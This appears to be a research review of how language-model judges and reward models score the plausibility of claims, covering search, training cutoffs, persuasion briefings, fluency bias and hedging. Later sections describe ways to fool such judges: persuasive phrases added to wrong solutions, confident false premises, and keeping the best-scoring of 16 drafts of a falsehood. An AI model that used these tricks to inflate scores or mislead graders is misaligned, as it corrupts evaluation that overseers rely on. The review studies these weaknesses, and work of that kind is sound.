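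Search results helped most on the claims people wrote. When Vazhentsev and colleagues added five Google snippets to the prompt, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.74 on the English claims and from 0.52 to 0.73 on the multilingual ones. Llama's score stayed the same or fell slightly on each of the other seven datasets. The other two models, which did worse than Llama on trivia from memory, also improved on trivia with the snippets. Ministral rose from 0.64 to 0.76 and Phi-4-mini from 0.63 to 0.78.

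Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on the real-world claims, and a Google search for such a claim may well return the verdict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from finding the answer rather than from weighing evidence. Finding published verdicts is still useful for screening old rumours, but it won't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet.

### Events after the model's training

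New claims are the hardest to judge from stored knowledge, because the model finished training before the event. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023, and eight later events or topics, including the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and the Paris Olympics.

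For each one, GPT-4o wrote 30 false claims, and the researchers compiled five true ones from news outlets, official sites and Wikipedia, for a total of 240 false claims and 40 true ones. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, while playing one of 50 simulated American adults with profiles from a real survey. Each rating was in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't compare claims.

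True claims scored 0.77 points higher than false ones on average, with an AUROC of 0.682. To see how much depended on knowledge, Guo and colleagues had separately asked the model for a verdict on each false claim and its reason:

- For 108 false claims, the model reported no reliable factual basis. The true claims scored only 0.28 points higher than these.
- For 122, it reported general knowledge of the topic, such as that the World Economic Forum doesn't implant microchips in people. The true claims scored 1.27 points higher than these.

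The remaining ten fell into two minor categories. Both comparisons used the same 40 true claims, which had an average rating of 4.03. So the false claims averaged about 3.75 where the model had no facts and 2.76 where it had general knowledge.

This is good evidence that a model can reject some falsehoods about events it has never heard of. But part of the difference comes from how the claims were sorted. "General knowledge" meant enough knowledge to refute the claim, so that group consisted largely of claims the model had already found a reason to reject. The 0.28 is more informative, and it is small. Among the claims it covers, a randomly chosen true claim scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 60 percent of the time.

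#### A briefing on persuasion

Guo and colleagues wanted to improve the model's judgment without giving it any facts about the events. They identified the persuasive strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. About three quarters of the claims were false. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30 percent. Conspiracy theories, fear and invented information tended to appear together.

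The briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, including how common each one was and which ones appeared together. The model had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it. Some versions added a reminder that a strategy shows how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true. For comparison, another version simply asked the model to consider whether the claim was accurate.

| Briefing | True minus false, in points | AUROC |
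|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.682 |
| Question about accuracy | 0.77 | 0.666 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 | 0.686 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 | 0.818 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 | 0.812 |

The strategies account for all of the improvement in AUROC. Adding the reminder moved the ratings of true and false claims further apart but didn't improve their ranking. The wider gap might still be useful to someone with a fixed cut-off. With both the strategies and the reminder in the briefing, the average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false ones.

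The full briefing widened the gap most on false claims for which the model had no factual basis, by 1.38 points, compared with 1.19 where it had general knowledge. Guo and colleagues think that knowledge of strategies substitutes for missing facts. This seems right, because the briefing contains nothing about bridges or the Olympics, so the extra accuracy has to come from how the claims are written.

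#### Why the reminder mattered

The strategies did harm on their own with a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table covers the same 40 true claims and only those false claims for which each model reported no factual basis (108 for GPT-4o-mini and 105 for Gemini).

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini, AUROC | Gemini, AUROC | Gemini, true claims | Gemini, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 0.680 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
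| Question about accuracy | 0.593 | 0.701 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Reminder only | 0.626 | 0.742 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
| Strategies only | 0.767 | 0.602 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Strategies and reminder | 0.777 | 0.812 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

After learning the strategies, Gemini trusted true claims less and false claims as much as before. The reminder reversed this. Gemini probably treated persuasive features as signs of falsehood, even though true claims have them too. Several of the 40 true claims, for example, appeal to authority by citing the FBI.

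The briefing makes that mistake easy because it lists how common each strategy is in a collection of mostly false claims. A cue is useful only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones. If two thirds of accurate news reports also cite an authority, spotting such a citation doesn't help tell whether a claim is true.

The reminder also told the models to judge a claim's factual plausibility separately from its style, and to be sceptical only if the claim was both persuasive in style and implausible. The reminder alone raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.74. Gemini also had more information to draw on, because its training data runs to January 2025, after most of the events. Guo and colleagues had to rely on Gemini's self-report that it lacked facts about the false claims.

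#### The same briefing for people

In July 2026, 749 American adults each rated 20 of the claims after one of the same five briefings. On average, the full briefing didn't significantly help them tell true claims from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 2.05 points with no briefing and 2.28 with the full one.

AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, but the increase was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded three of 752 people. The three had entered through a leaked survey link, which was a good reason to exclude them, but a result that depends on so few people is weak evidence.

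On topics that participants said were unfamiliar, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points on familiar topics. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance. Average belief in true claims stayed at 5.08, so the briefing didn't make people more cynical about them.

More people dropped out of the groups that had to read about strategies (15 percent compared with 8 percent), so those who stayed may have been more patient or more motivated. The AUROCs also don't show that unbriefed people are better judges than the model, because these people took the survey in 2026 and had lived through the events, whereas GPT-4o-mini's training ended before the events happened.

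#### When the writer has the briefing too

A description of what makes falsehoods persuasive can also help someone write them, so Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some with no guidance and others with increasingly detailed information about the strategies. Without a briefing, GPT-4o-mini rated the unguided claims 2.68 on average and the most believable guided ones 2.94.

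The full briefing more than cancelled the writer's advantage. It lowered ratings by 0.60 points on average, and the most believable set ended up 0.32 points below the unguided claims' starting rating. Gemini showed the same pattern on a sample of 500 claims.

All 2,000 claims were false, so a judge that rated all claims as less plausible, whether true or false, would have produced the same result. That explanation is less likely because the full briefing raised belief in true claims in the earlier experiment. The test was also easier because the writer never saw the judge's ratings and could not revise.

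#### Did the writing style give the false claims away?

GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in the main experiment, while the true ones came from news, official pages and Wikipedia. The judge could therefore have done well by recognising how language models write. As a precaution, Guo and colleagues used true and false claims about the same events and of similar length, with medians of 17 and 19 words. They also published the 40 true claims with their sources, and they say the results apply only to AI-written misinformation.

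These steps don't remove the problem. Many of the true claims read like encyclopedia sentences, full of exact dates and figures. Examples include the minute when the ship that hit the Baltimore bridge lost power and the share of the population covered by the FBI's crime figures, 95.6 percent.

Other results in the same study suggest that authorship matters. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini rated 2,000 generated claims and 778 fact-checked claims that had circulated, scoring each on how believable it was and how likely it was to be AI-written. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.78. Some of that correlation may be because the model gave both ratings in the same reply, and because a claim that seems absurd may also seem artificial.

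The 0.29-point difference in average scores is harder to dismiss. Circulating claims averaged 3.13 and generated ones about 2.84. Truth probably explains little of that difference, since most fact-checked claims in the larger collection are false. When the model had no factual basis, true and false claims differed by almost the same amount, 0.28 points. The two tests used different sets of claims, so the match may be a coincidence, but authorship alone could plausibly account for the whole 0.28-point gap.

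Another problem is that much of the rise from 0.682 to 0.818 with the briefing could come from overlap between the briefing and the instructions used to write the false claims. GPT-4o had a list of the persuasion strategies when it wrote 192 of the 240 false claims, usually with information about how common they are or how they combine, and the briefing gave the judge much of the same information. GPT-4o wrote the other 48 without guidance. The overlap can't be the only reason the briefing works, because in the 2,000-claim test the briefing also lowered belief in the unguided claims.

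A more convincing test would have the same model write both the true and the false claims, as Schuster and colleagues did with fake news in 2020, or would create each false claim by changing one detail in a true one. Without such a control, a test can measure something else. *Beyond Belief* (2026) also asked models to distinguish generated text about recent events from genuine text, and an audit found that most of the accepted generated items were true or impossible to verify. It acknowledges that this part of its evaluation measures whether models can recognise generated content, not whether they can detect falsehoods.

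#### When only the fact differs

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, come much closer to matched pairs. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among their models. Each fact gives a true claim with the current value and a false one with the old value. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March, so the two claims differ only in the name.

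Without search, seven model configurations judged between 46 and 58 percent of such claims correctly, excluding those they said they couldn't verify. When style was held constant and the models lacked the relevant fact, their accuracy was about the same as chance. These results are probably a better guide than Guo and colleagues' to how well a judge model can assess a well-written claim about recent news.

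The test is a little harder than one about entirely new events, because the models had often learned the outdated value as a fact. A model that relies on what it learned in training will accept the outdated claim and reject the current one. The models also gave verdicts instead of scores, which may have hidden a weak ability to rank the claims.

### Widely repeated misconceptions

Unlike an outdated fact, a popular misconception was never true, but a model's training text may repeat it many times, perhaps more often than the correction. More training data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Truth probes scored most of Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods as true for much the same reason.

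*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models learn to separate what is true from what sounds true. It first shows a model claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. For these claims, sounding true and being true go together. The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by how true they sound will get these wrong.

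As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, so their performance didn't improve steadily. These were raw language models that had to infer the task from examples, and a finished chatbot that is asked a direct question may do better. Still, the result suggests that knowing more facts doesn't automatically make a model rely on them.

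The standard test for finished models is TruthfulQA, the collection of misconception questions that also supplied the topics for the DeFaBel essays. Its newer version has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the answers apart using six surface features, including length, hedging and number of negations. Their simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715 without access to the questions.

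Negation contributed most to the AUROC, which fell to 0.592 without the two features that measure it. When a question invites a misconception, the right answer is often a denial, so a judge that favours denials will look well informed. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs in which the features most clearly indicated the right answer. On the remaining 476 pairs, the same features gave an AUROC of only 0.528.

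A score of around 0.7 on the original TruthfulQA pairs is therefore no evidence of knowledge, though this doesn't mean that models do well on them because they count negations. The problem is worse in other tests. In HaluEval, a popular collection of correct and made-up answers, the six features reach 0.973, largely because the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.

Evidence about misconceptions in specific fields is limited. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report an average error rate of 44.8 percent for the models and 36.2 percent for the people. The models reportedly did better on myths that scientists have often debunked in print, such as the claim that screens cause autism, and worse on myths about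 autistic people's social and emotional lives.

The pattern is plausible, since a model can only learn a correction that someone has written down, but the headline figures aren't reliable. The study compares how strongly the models agreed with each statement to the share of people who agreed with it, and these are different measures. In the statement-by-statement results, the average human error is also closer to 24 percent, if agreeing with a myth or failing to agree with a fact counts as an error.

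Famous myths are probably less of a problem for a plausibility score, because published corrections of them are easy to find. A mistake that many sources repeat but few correct is a bigger problem, because the model would probably give it a high score regardless of how the score is extracted.

### What search adds, and how it fails

A model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on its memory, although its score is then no longer a judgment of plausibility alone. Search makes models much more accurate on recent facts. In Walters and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy on the paired claims by 27 to 42 points, to between 77 and 94 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of an OpenAI model, reached 97.5 percent with its own web search, far higher than with any scoring method or briefing.

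The remaining mistakes often happen when the model could have found the right answer. In one case, Luna had to check a claim that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although he had left five months earlier. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and declared the claim accurate, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. A reader would see a confident verdict with an apparently excellent source.

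Luna answered without opening a page in 54 percent of its searches. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues also gave each one the same fixed list of ten results per fact, always including a page with the current answer. With these lists, models opened nothing in 3 to 76 percent of searches, depending on the model. Across all models and types of question, answers based only on the search snippets were out of date 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened.

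Sports were the worst area. The open models gave out-of-date information in 20 percent of their snippet-only answers about players who had changed clubs. The old club appeared in the snippets for 70 percent of these players, about as often as the new one.

Models might skip the page when a question looks easy or when the snippets look conclusive, so the link between snippets and errors doesn't prove that opening a page would have prevented them. A smaller experiment tested this directly by having three models check outdated claims that named a player's former club, first with no evidence, then with a list of search results, and finally with the player's current Wikipedia page already in the prompt. The table shows how often they accepted the claims.

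| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Supplying the page almost eliminated the errors of two models. Search results alone helped gemma-4-31b, but qwen3-8b accepted far more outdated claims with them than without them. Every claim in this experiment was false, so qwen3-8b may have done well without search only because it rejected nearly everything. Old articles in the search results still named the old club, which led it to accept some of the claims.

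Even the right page didn't always change qwen3-8b's answer. Walters and colleagues examined the model's layers as it read a prompt that asserted the old club and then supplied a page naming the new one. When the model still answered with the old club, the new club often ranked higher in some of the upper layers, but the old one ranked higher by the last few. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club ranked higher throughout.

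These measurements show that the two answers compete, but not why the old one wins. Part of the reason may be that the model loses track of the task as it reads, since the question comes before everything it retrieves. In another experiment, the models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the full instructions after each page they opened corrected 41 of 157 failed checks.

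## How fluent and assured wording changes the score

People tend to believe a claim more when it is easy to read, and they can notice this ease without knowing any facts about the claim. Psychologists call it "processing fluency". Even the colour contrast between the letters and the background can make a difference, according to research reviewed in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Fluency depends on the reader as well as the text, since the same sentence is easier to read the second time.

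Repetition is the best-studied source of this ease. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements that few of them could check. Later they rate the truth of a second list that mixes new statements with some from the first. They rate the repeated ones as truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60 times in 100. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed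 participants some statements up to 27 times, and belief rose with the number of repetitions.

The illusory-truth effect can appear even when people have the relevant knowledge or earn money for accuracy, though repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect doesn't appear when people think about accuracy the first time they read the statements.

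### Why ease of reading can be a fair clue

*That's just like, your opinion, man* explains that fluency can be informative because a claim has one true version and many false ones, so people will usually have met the true one more often. Its example is the sentence that football's World Cup trophy was first called the Jules Rimet Trophy, which could be made false by naming Pelé, Maradona or Beckenbauer instead. A reader who finds a claim familiar therefore has a reason to believe it, even without remembering where they read it.

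How good a reason depends on how often true and false claims read smoothly:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{smooth}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose half of all claims are true, and 60 percent of the true ones but only 40 percent of the false ones read smoothly. A smooth claim then has a 60 percent chance of being true. If people who write false claims take more care with their wording, so that 60 percent of those read smoothly too, the chance drops to 50 percent. Smooth claims feel just as convincing as before, but that feeling no longer helps distinguish true claims from false ones.

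A popular misconception is worse because people see the false version more often than the true one. With $t$ at 40 percent and $f$ at 60 percent, a fluent claim is more likely to be false.

Ye and colleagues cite research in which participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood, and the illusory truth effect reversed. So trusting what reads easily seems to be at least partly a learned habit, which makes it more plausible that a language model could learn it too.

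### How a judge model could acquire the same habit

The model's training text may be one reason it rates well-written statements as more plausible. Publishers who check their facts usually also employ editors, so accurate text is probably better written on average than inaccurate text. Predicting such text doesn't particularly require a model to distinguish accuracy from good writing. Even if the model does distinguish them, a score based on perplexity favours often-repeated sentences.

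The other likely source is human feedback. Developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), *RM-Bench*, the training objective for the reward model is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)$$

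$R$ is the reward, $x$ is the question, $y_c$ is the answer people chose, and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. $\sigma$ is the function that turns a truth probe's weighted sum into a score. The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model will reward truth only as far as the raters favored it.

Training of this kind can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose raters choose the better-formatted of two otherwise equal answers 57 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when better formatting adds ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, to the reward. That is a small amount, but anyone who picks whichever of two such answers has the higher reward will get the better-formatted one every time.

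*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers in plain prose with answers that had the same content but used markdown, a code for headings, bold type and bullet points. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57 percent of the time on 30 pairs. Four of five judge models preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time on the same pairs, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the humans at 53 percent.

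Soumik scored each judge on the full set of pairs by subtracting the share of verdicts favoring plain prose from the share favoring markdown, so a judge with no preference would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

One would expect this if training had amplified a mild human preference, but Soumik didn't trace the preference to its source, and two annotators are too few to generalize much about people. The differences between the judges show that the preference isn't inevitable.

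### Plain truths against polished falsehoods

A preference for markdown does no harm if the judge still picks correct answers over incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether nearly 40 reward models do this. For most of the test, GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then produced three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. The reward model had to score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one, regardless of either one's style.

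In one example, a reward model scored two nearly identical answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The wrong one, which replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", scored 4.47. A longer wrong answer that added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66.

The table shows how often three of the models scored the correct answer higher. Skywork had the best overall average, Nemotron is a very large model from Nvidia, and SOLAR is a chatbot that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model.

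| Reward model | Correct answer more polished | Same style | Wrong answer more polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much style counts. Suppose correctness moves the comparison by an amount $c$ and polish by an amount $f$, both in standard deviations of the remaining noise. The three accuracies are then:

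$$\Phi(c+f), \qquad \Phi(c), \qquad \Phi(c-f)$$

For Skywork, a correctness weight of $c = 0.60$ and a polish weight of $f = 0.65$ give 89, 73 and 48 percent, close to the real figures. Skywork, the best reward model in the test, therefore gave polish about as much weight as correctness. Fitting SOLAR's results takes a small negative $f$, because SOLAR slightly favoured the plainer answers.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on the subject. Skywork did far better on safety questions than on any others, but many safety questions concern whether an answer should refuse a harmful request, which has little to do with truth. When the wrong answer was the more polished one, Skywork chose correctly only 28.4 percent of the time on mathematics questions and 30.7 percent on programming questions.

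In this test, "polish" mostly means length. In the general-knowledge questions, the short answers averaged about 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490. A long answer with one mistake may contain more correct information than a short answer with none, and people might reasonably prefer it. A model trained to predict preferences can therefore be right to score the long answer higher, but that makes the score a poor measure of truth. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh style differently.

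### Padding and emotion in newer judges

The newest evidence comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026), which tested five judge models from 2026 and two older ones on pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in a pair were correct, but one was clearer. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one of them, either padding it with redundant phrases or giving it a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. For example, an angry solution to a sum about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

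The figures below show how the rewriting changed the share of verdicts for the rewritten answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Clearer answer padded | Weaker answer padded | Clearer answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +13 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +2 | −61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −1 | −70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −2 | −60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −1 | −55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −1 | −68 |
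| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −4 | −77 |

Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it and every 2026 model less likely to, although the prompt told the judges to ignore length. Padding the weaker answer had only a small effect on the newer judges because they almost never chose it even without padding. Soumik's judges were released between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 models, and their results were mixed. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred answers expanded to nearly three times their original length, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

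The old advice that judge models give long answers higher scores is out of date, at least for answers that repeat themselves. But the 2026 models still marked down emotional wording about as much as GPT-4o did. A correct answer from someone upset or excited could therefore score lower than a calm answer that explains things less clearly.

However, both answers were correct and the prompt asked which was better, so a judge could identify the angry answer as correct and still choose the other one. The emotional versions may also have been less clear, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. These results measure preference, and would apply to plausibility only if judges also rate the answers they don't prefer as less believable, which the experiment didn't test.

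Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When the clearer answer was rewritten in emotional language, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent. Across the emotional rewrites and three other kinds of change, the typical model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 in about a fifth of cases. Those shifts would affect a plausibility score that has a fixed cut-off or serves as a reward in training. The better-calibrated models weren't less biased.

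### Hedged and assured answers

Assurance is the style that matters most for confident falsehoods. In *EMBER*, the test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a judge model receives a question, the correct answer for reference, and a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot was right. Some versions of the chatbot's answer include a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and others include an expression of confidence such as "I am confident that", without changing the fact that the answer gives.

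This is how often two judges, the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3, accepted answers that GPT-4 had originally written:

| Answer | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no marker | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Correct, with stated confidence | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Correct, hedged | 47.8% | 91.8% |
| Wrong, no marker | 53.2% | 32.1% |
| Wrong, with stated confidence | 38.4% | 26.3% |
| Wrong, hedged | 12.8% | 23.8% |

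The small judge accepted hedged correct answers no more often than unhedged wrong ones, even though it was given the right answer. Hedging made it reject nearly everything more often, so much of the change is a shift toward rejection. But its ability to tell right from wrong, measured by d′, also fell from about 1.6 to 1.1. Hedges on correct answers barely affected the large judge. On answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the small judge's drop was smaller, from 92.4 to 66.6 percent.

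Both judges accepted answers with phrases like "I am confident that" slightly less often than answers with no marker of confidence or doubt. A writer trying to convince such a judge would therefore do better to leave out signs of doubt than to add claims of confidence. Most confident falsehoods are already written without signs of doubt.

Human judges who saw the same kinds of answers based their verdicts on correctness and hardly reacted to the markers. They had the reference answer too, so this doesn't show that people resist assured wording when they can't check the answer. Some hedges also change what an answer claims. A judge might reasonably mark down an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer", because that opening partly withdraws what follows.

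When a judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, the effect of assertive wording depends on the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the verdicts shifted. They shifted by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt. One way of structuring the judge's reasoning raised the shift to 8 to 14 points, and another cut it to 2 points or less.

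Newer judges may not penalize hedging. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measures how strongly traits of answers are associated with judges' preferences. Assertiveness scores 0.149, almost the same as depth (0.147) and specificity (0.141). Expressed uncertainty has a much weaker but still positive association, at 0.057. Good answers probably have several of these traits together, so these figures don't show the effect of assertiveness on its own.

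#### A confident false premise

A false claim can also reach a model inside a question. In *Battling Misinformation*, Sakib, Das and Ahmed (2025) asked eight small open models questions such as how long the sun takes to go from sunrise to sunset, given that it rises in the west. The false premise began with either "As we know" or "I think". They counted an attempt to mislead a model as successful if the model answered without correcting the premise.

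The confident wording succeeded more often on six of the eight models, by 4 to 17 percentage points. On LLaVA, for example, 67 percent of the confident premises succeeded, compared with 49 percent of the tentative ones. The tentative wording succeeded more often on the other two models. With Phi-3, success rose from 53 percent for "As we know" to 92 percent for "I think", which Sakib and colleagues don't really explain. With Llama 3.1, it rose from 4.8 to 7.7 percent, a difference of about six questions.

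The choice of model clearly matters more than the wording, since the confident premises fooled Llama 3.1 about 5 percent of the time and Falcon 74 percent. A model that answers without a correction may have detected the mistake without mentioning it. That seems likely for some of the most successful premises, which were hardly false. One put the Sistine Chapel in Rome, when it is in Vatican City, and another called the Amazon the world's longest river, as some sources do. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) points out that open models have improved a great deal since this work was done and calls for new experiments.

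### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

Mathematics is a harder test of a style effect because a judge can check the solution itself. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six collections. Fourteen judge models scored each solution from 0 to 5, both as written and with a persuasive phrase added. The phrases were of seven kinds, all irrelevant to the mathematics.

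They conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but the effects are small. In the detailed results for four of the judges, the largest increase was 8 percent, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one collection rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two kinds of phrase had a stronger effect, raising one of Qwen 2.5 14B's average scores by 10.6 percent, from 3.02 to 3.34.

The evidence that persuasive phrases raise GPT-4o's scores is weak. Its scores rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of phrase and collection, and across all 42 they fell by about 0.7 percent on average. Hwang and colleagues report an average increase for each kind of phrase, but they average only the cases in which the score went up, so the result could not have been negative. GPT-4o may still have reacted to one or two kinds of phrase.

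The scores without any persuasion are more worrying. GPT-4o gave the flawed solutions average scores of 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them 3.9 to 4.4. Some of this credit may be fair for a solution with a single slip. The experiment included no correct solutions, so it can't show whether a persuasive phrase would ever raise a wrong solution's score above a right one's.

A smaller test had Qwen 2.5 14B choose between two solutions. The most effective kind of phrase raised one side's wins from 36 to 42 percent, while the other side's wins fell only from 41 to 40.5 percent, so the phrase mostly turned ties into wins.

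Larger models weren't reliably better at resisting the phrases, which raised scores more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 8B version. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some kinds of phrase. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the judge included the phrases in its reasoning.

### Is a style-biased score still useful?

A defender of plausibility scores could accept all of these results but object that the experiments are artificial, because researchers deliberately break the link between good writing and truth. In ordinary text that link may hold, and a judge that uses it would be right more often. Skywork was 89 percent accurate when the correct answer was also the more polished one, which shows how much a judge could gain.

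A legal benchmark provides the best evidence of how strong the link is in realistic answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) collected 11,055 written answers from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judge models scored each answer for relevance (how directly it addressed the question) and for correctness, by comparing it with an expert's answer. The models' average relevance ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but correctness averaged 0.37, and the correlation between the two across all answers was 0.08.

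Answers that sounded relevant to the question were hardly more likely to be right. But nearly all the answers were highly relevant, which limits how strongly relevance could correlate with correctness. Relevance also differs from fluency, since a well-written answer can miss the question.

Length correlated more strongly with correctness, at 0.21. Some of that may come from the scoring, which gives credit for every statement that matches the expert's, so a longer answer has more chances to match. Even if none of it does, length accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in correctness. This evidence suggests that surface features carry only a little information about correctness in ordinary answers. However, all the answers came from language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Style might reveal more in a collection written by both careful experts and careless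 amateurs.

#### Do stronger judges resist?

Stronger judges seem to resist some kinds of style. Hedges halved the small Llama 3's acceptance of correct answers but barely affected the large one's. The 2026 judges no longer reward padding, and swapping the order of two answers hardly affects their verdicts, though it changed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They are also better at noticing nonsense. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the clearer answer with gibberish but kept its correct result, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to react in about 35 percent of cases beyond chance, and the 2026 judges in 2 to 10 percent. One of the broken solutions uses unicorn horns to calculate the price of a pen, so the test isn't subtle.

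But emotion still strongly affects the same judges, and Hwang and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. More importantly, a judge that can work out or look up the right answer needs to rely less on style. The hedging test supplied the correct answer, and the mathematics tests let the judge calculate it, so neither shows how a strong model would score a confident false claim when it doesn't have the correct answer.

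#### A biased score can still rank well

A bias that affects every claim equally doesn't change how the claims rank. In the Colombian study, a second judge model scored answers about half a point lower than human experts did on a five-point scale, but it ranked the 15 models almost as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.88.

That result is less reassuring for anyone screening single claims. Manrique and colleagues found that the second judge's scores correlated with the main correctness scores at 0.97 across whole models, but at only 0.56 across individual answers. Ranking models averages over hundreds of answers, which cancels many individual mistakes.

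Style bias also affects some claims more than others. If polish is unrelated to truth, it adds noise to the ranking and lowers the AUROC somewhat. If true claims are better written, the bias improves the ranking. The bias is a serious problem when the false claims are the polished ones, and Skywork did slightly worse than a coin toss in that case. Which case applies depends on who wrote the claims, so a score that works well on encyclopedia articles and spam may fail on claims written by a skilled liar.

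## Invented evidence and arguments written to convince the model

Adversarial writing is text that someone composes or revises to make a particular reader believe it or a particular judge model score it highly. A score that works on ordinary text can fail badly on adversarial writing. A liar can produce such writing without knowing which features raise the score, by writing several versions of a false claim, scoring them all with the model and publishing the one that scores highest.

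### Keeping the best of 16 drafts

Suppose the plausibility scores of true and false texts follow bell curves of equal width, and true texts score one standard deviation higher on average. The AUROC is then about 0.76, good enough for a rough filter. But suppose a writer produces 16 random drafts of a falsehood and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that draft scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for false texts, so falsehoods selected this way score higher on average than true texts.

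The AUROC is now the chance that a random truth outscores all 16 drafts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int \Phi(x)^{16}\,\varphi(x-1)\,dx \approx 0.25$$

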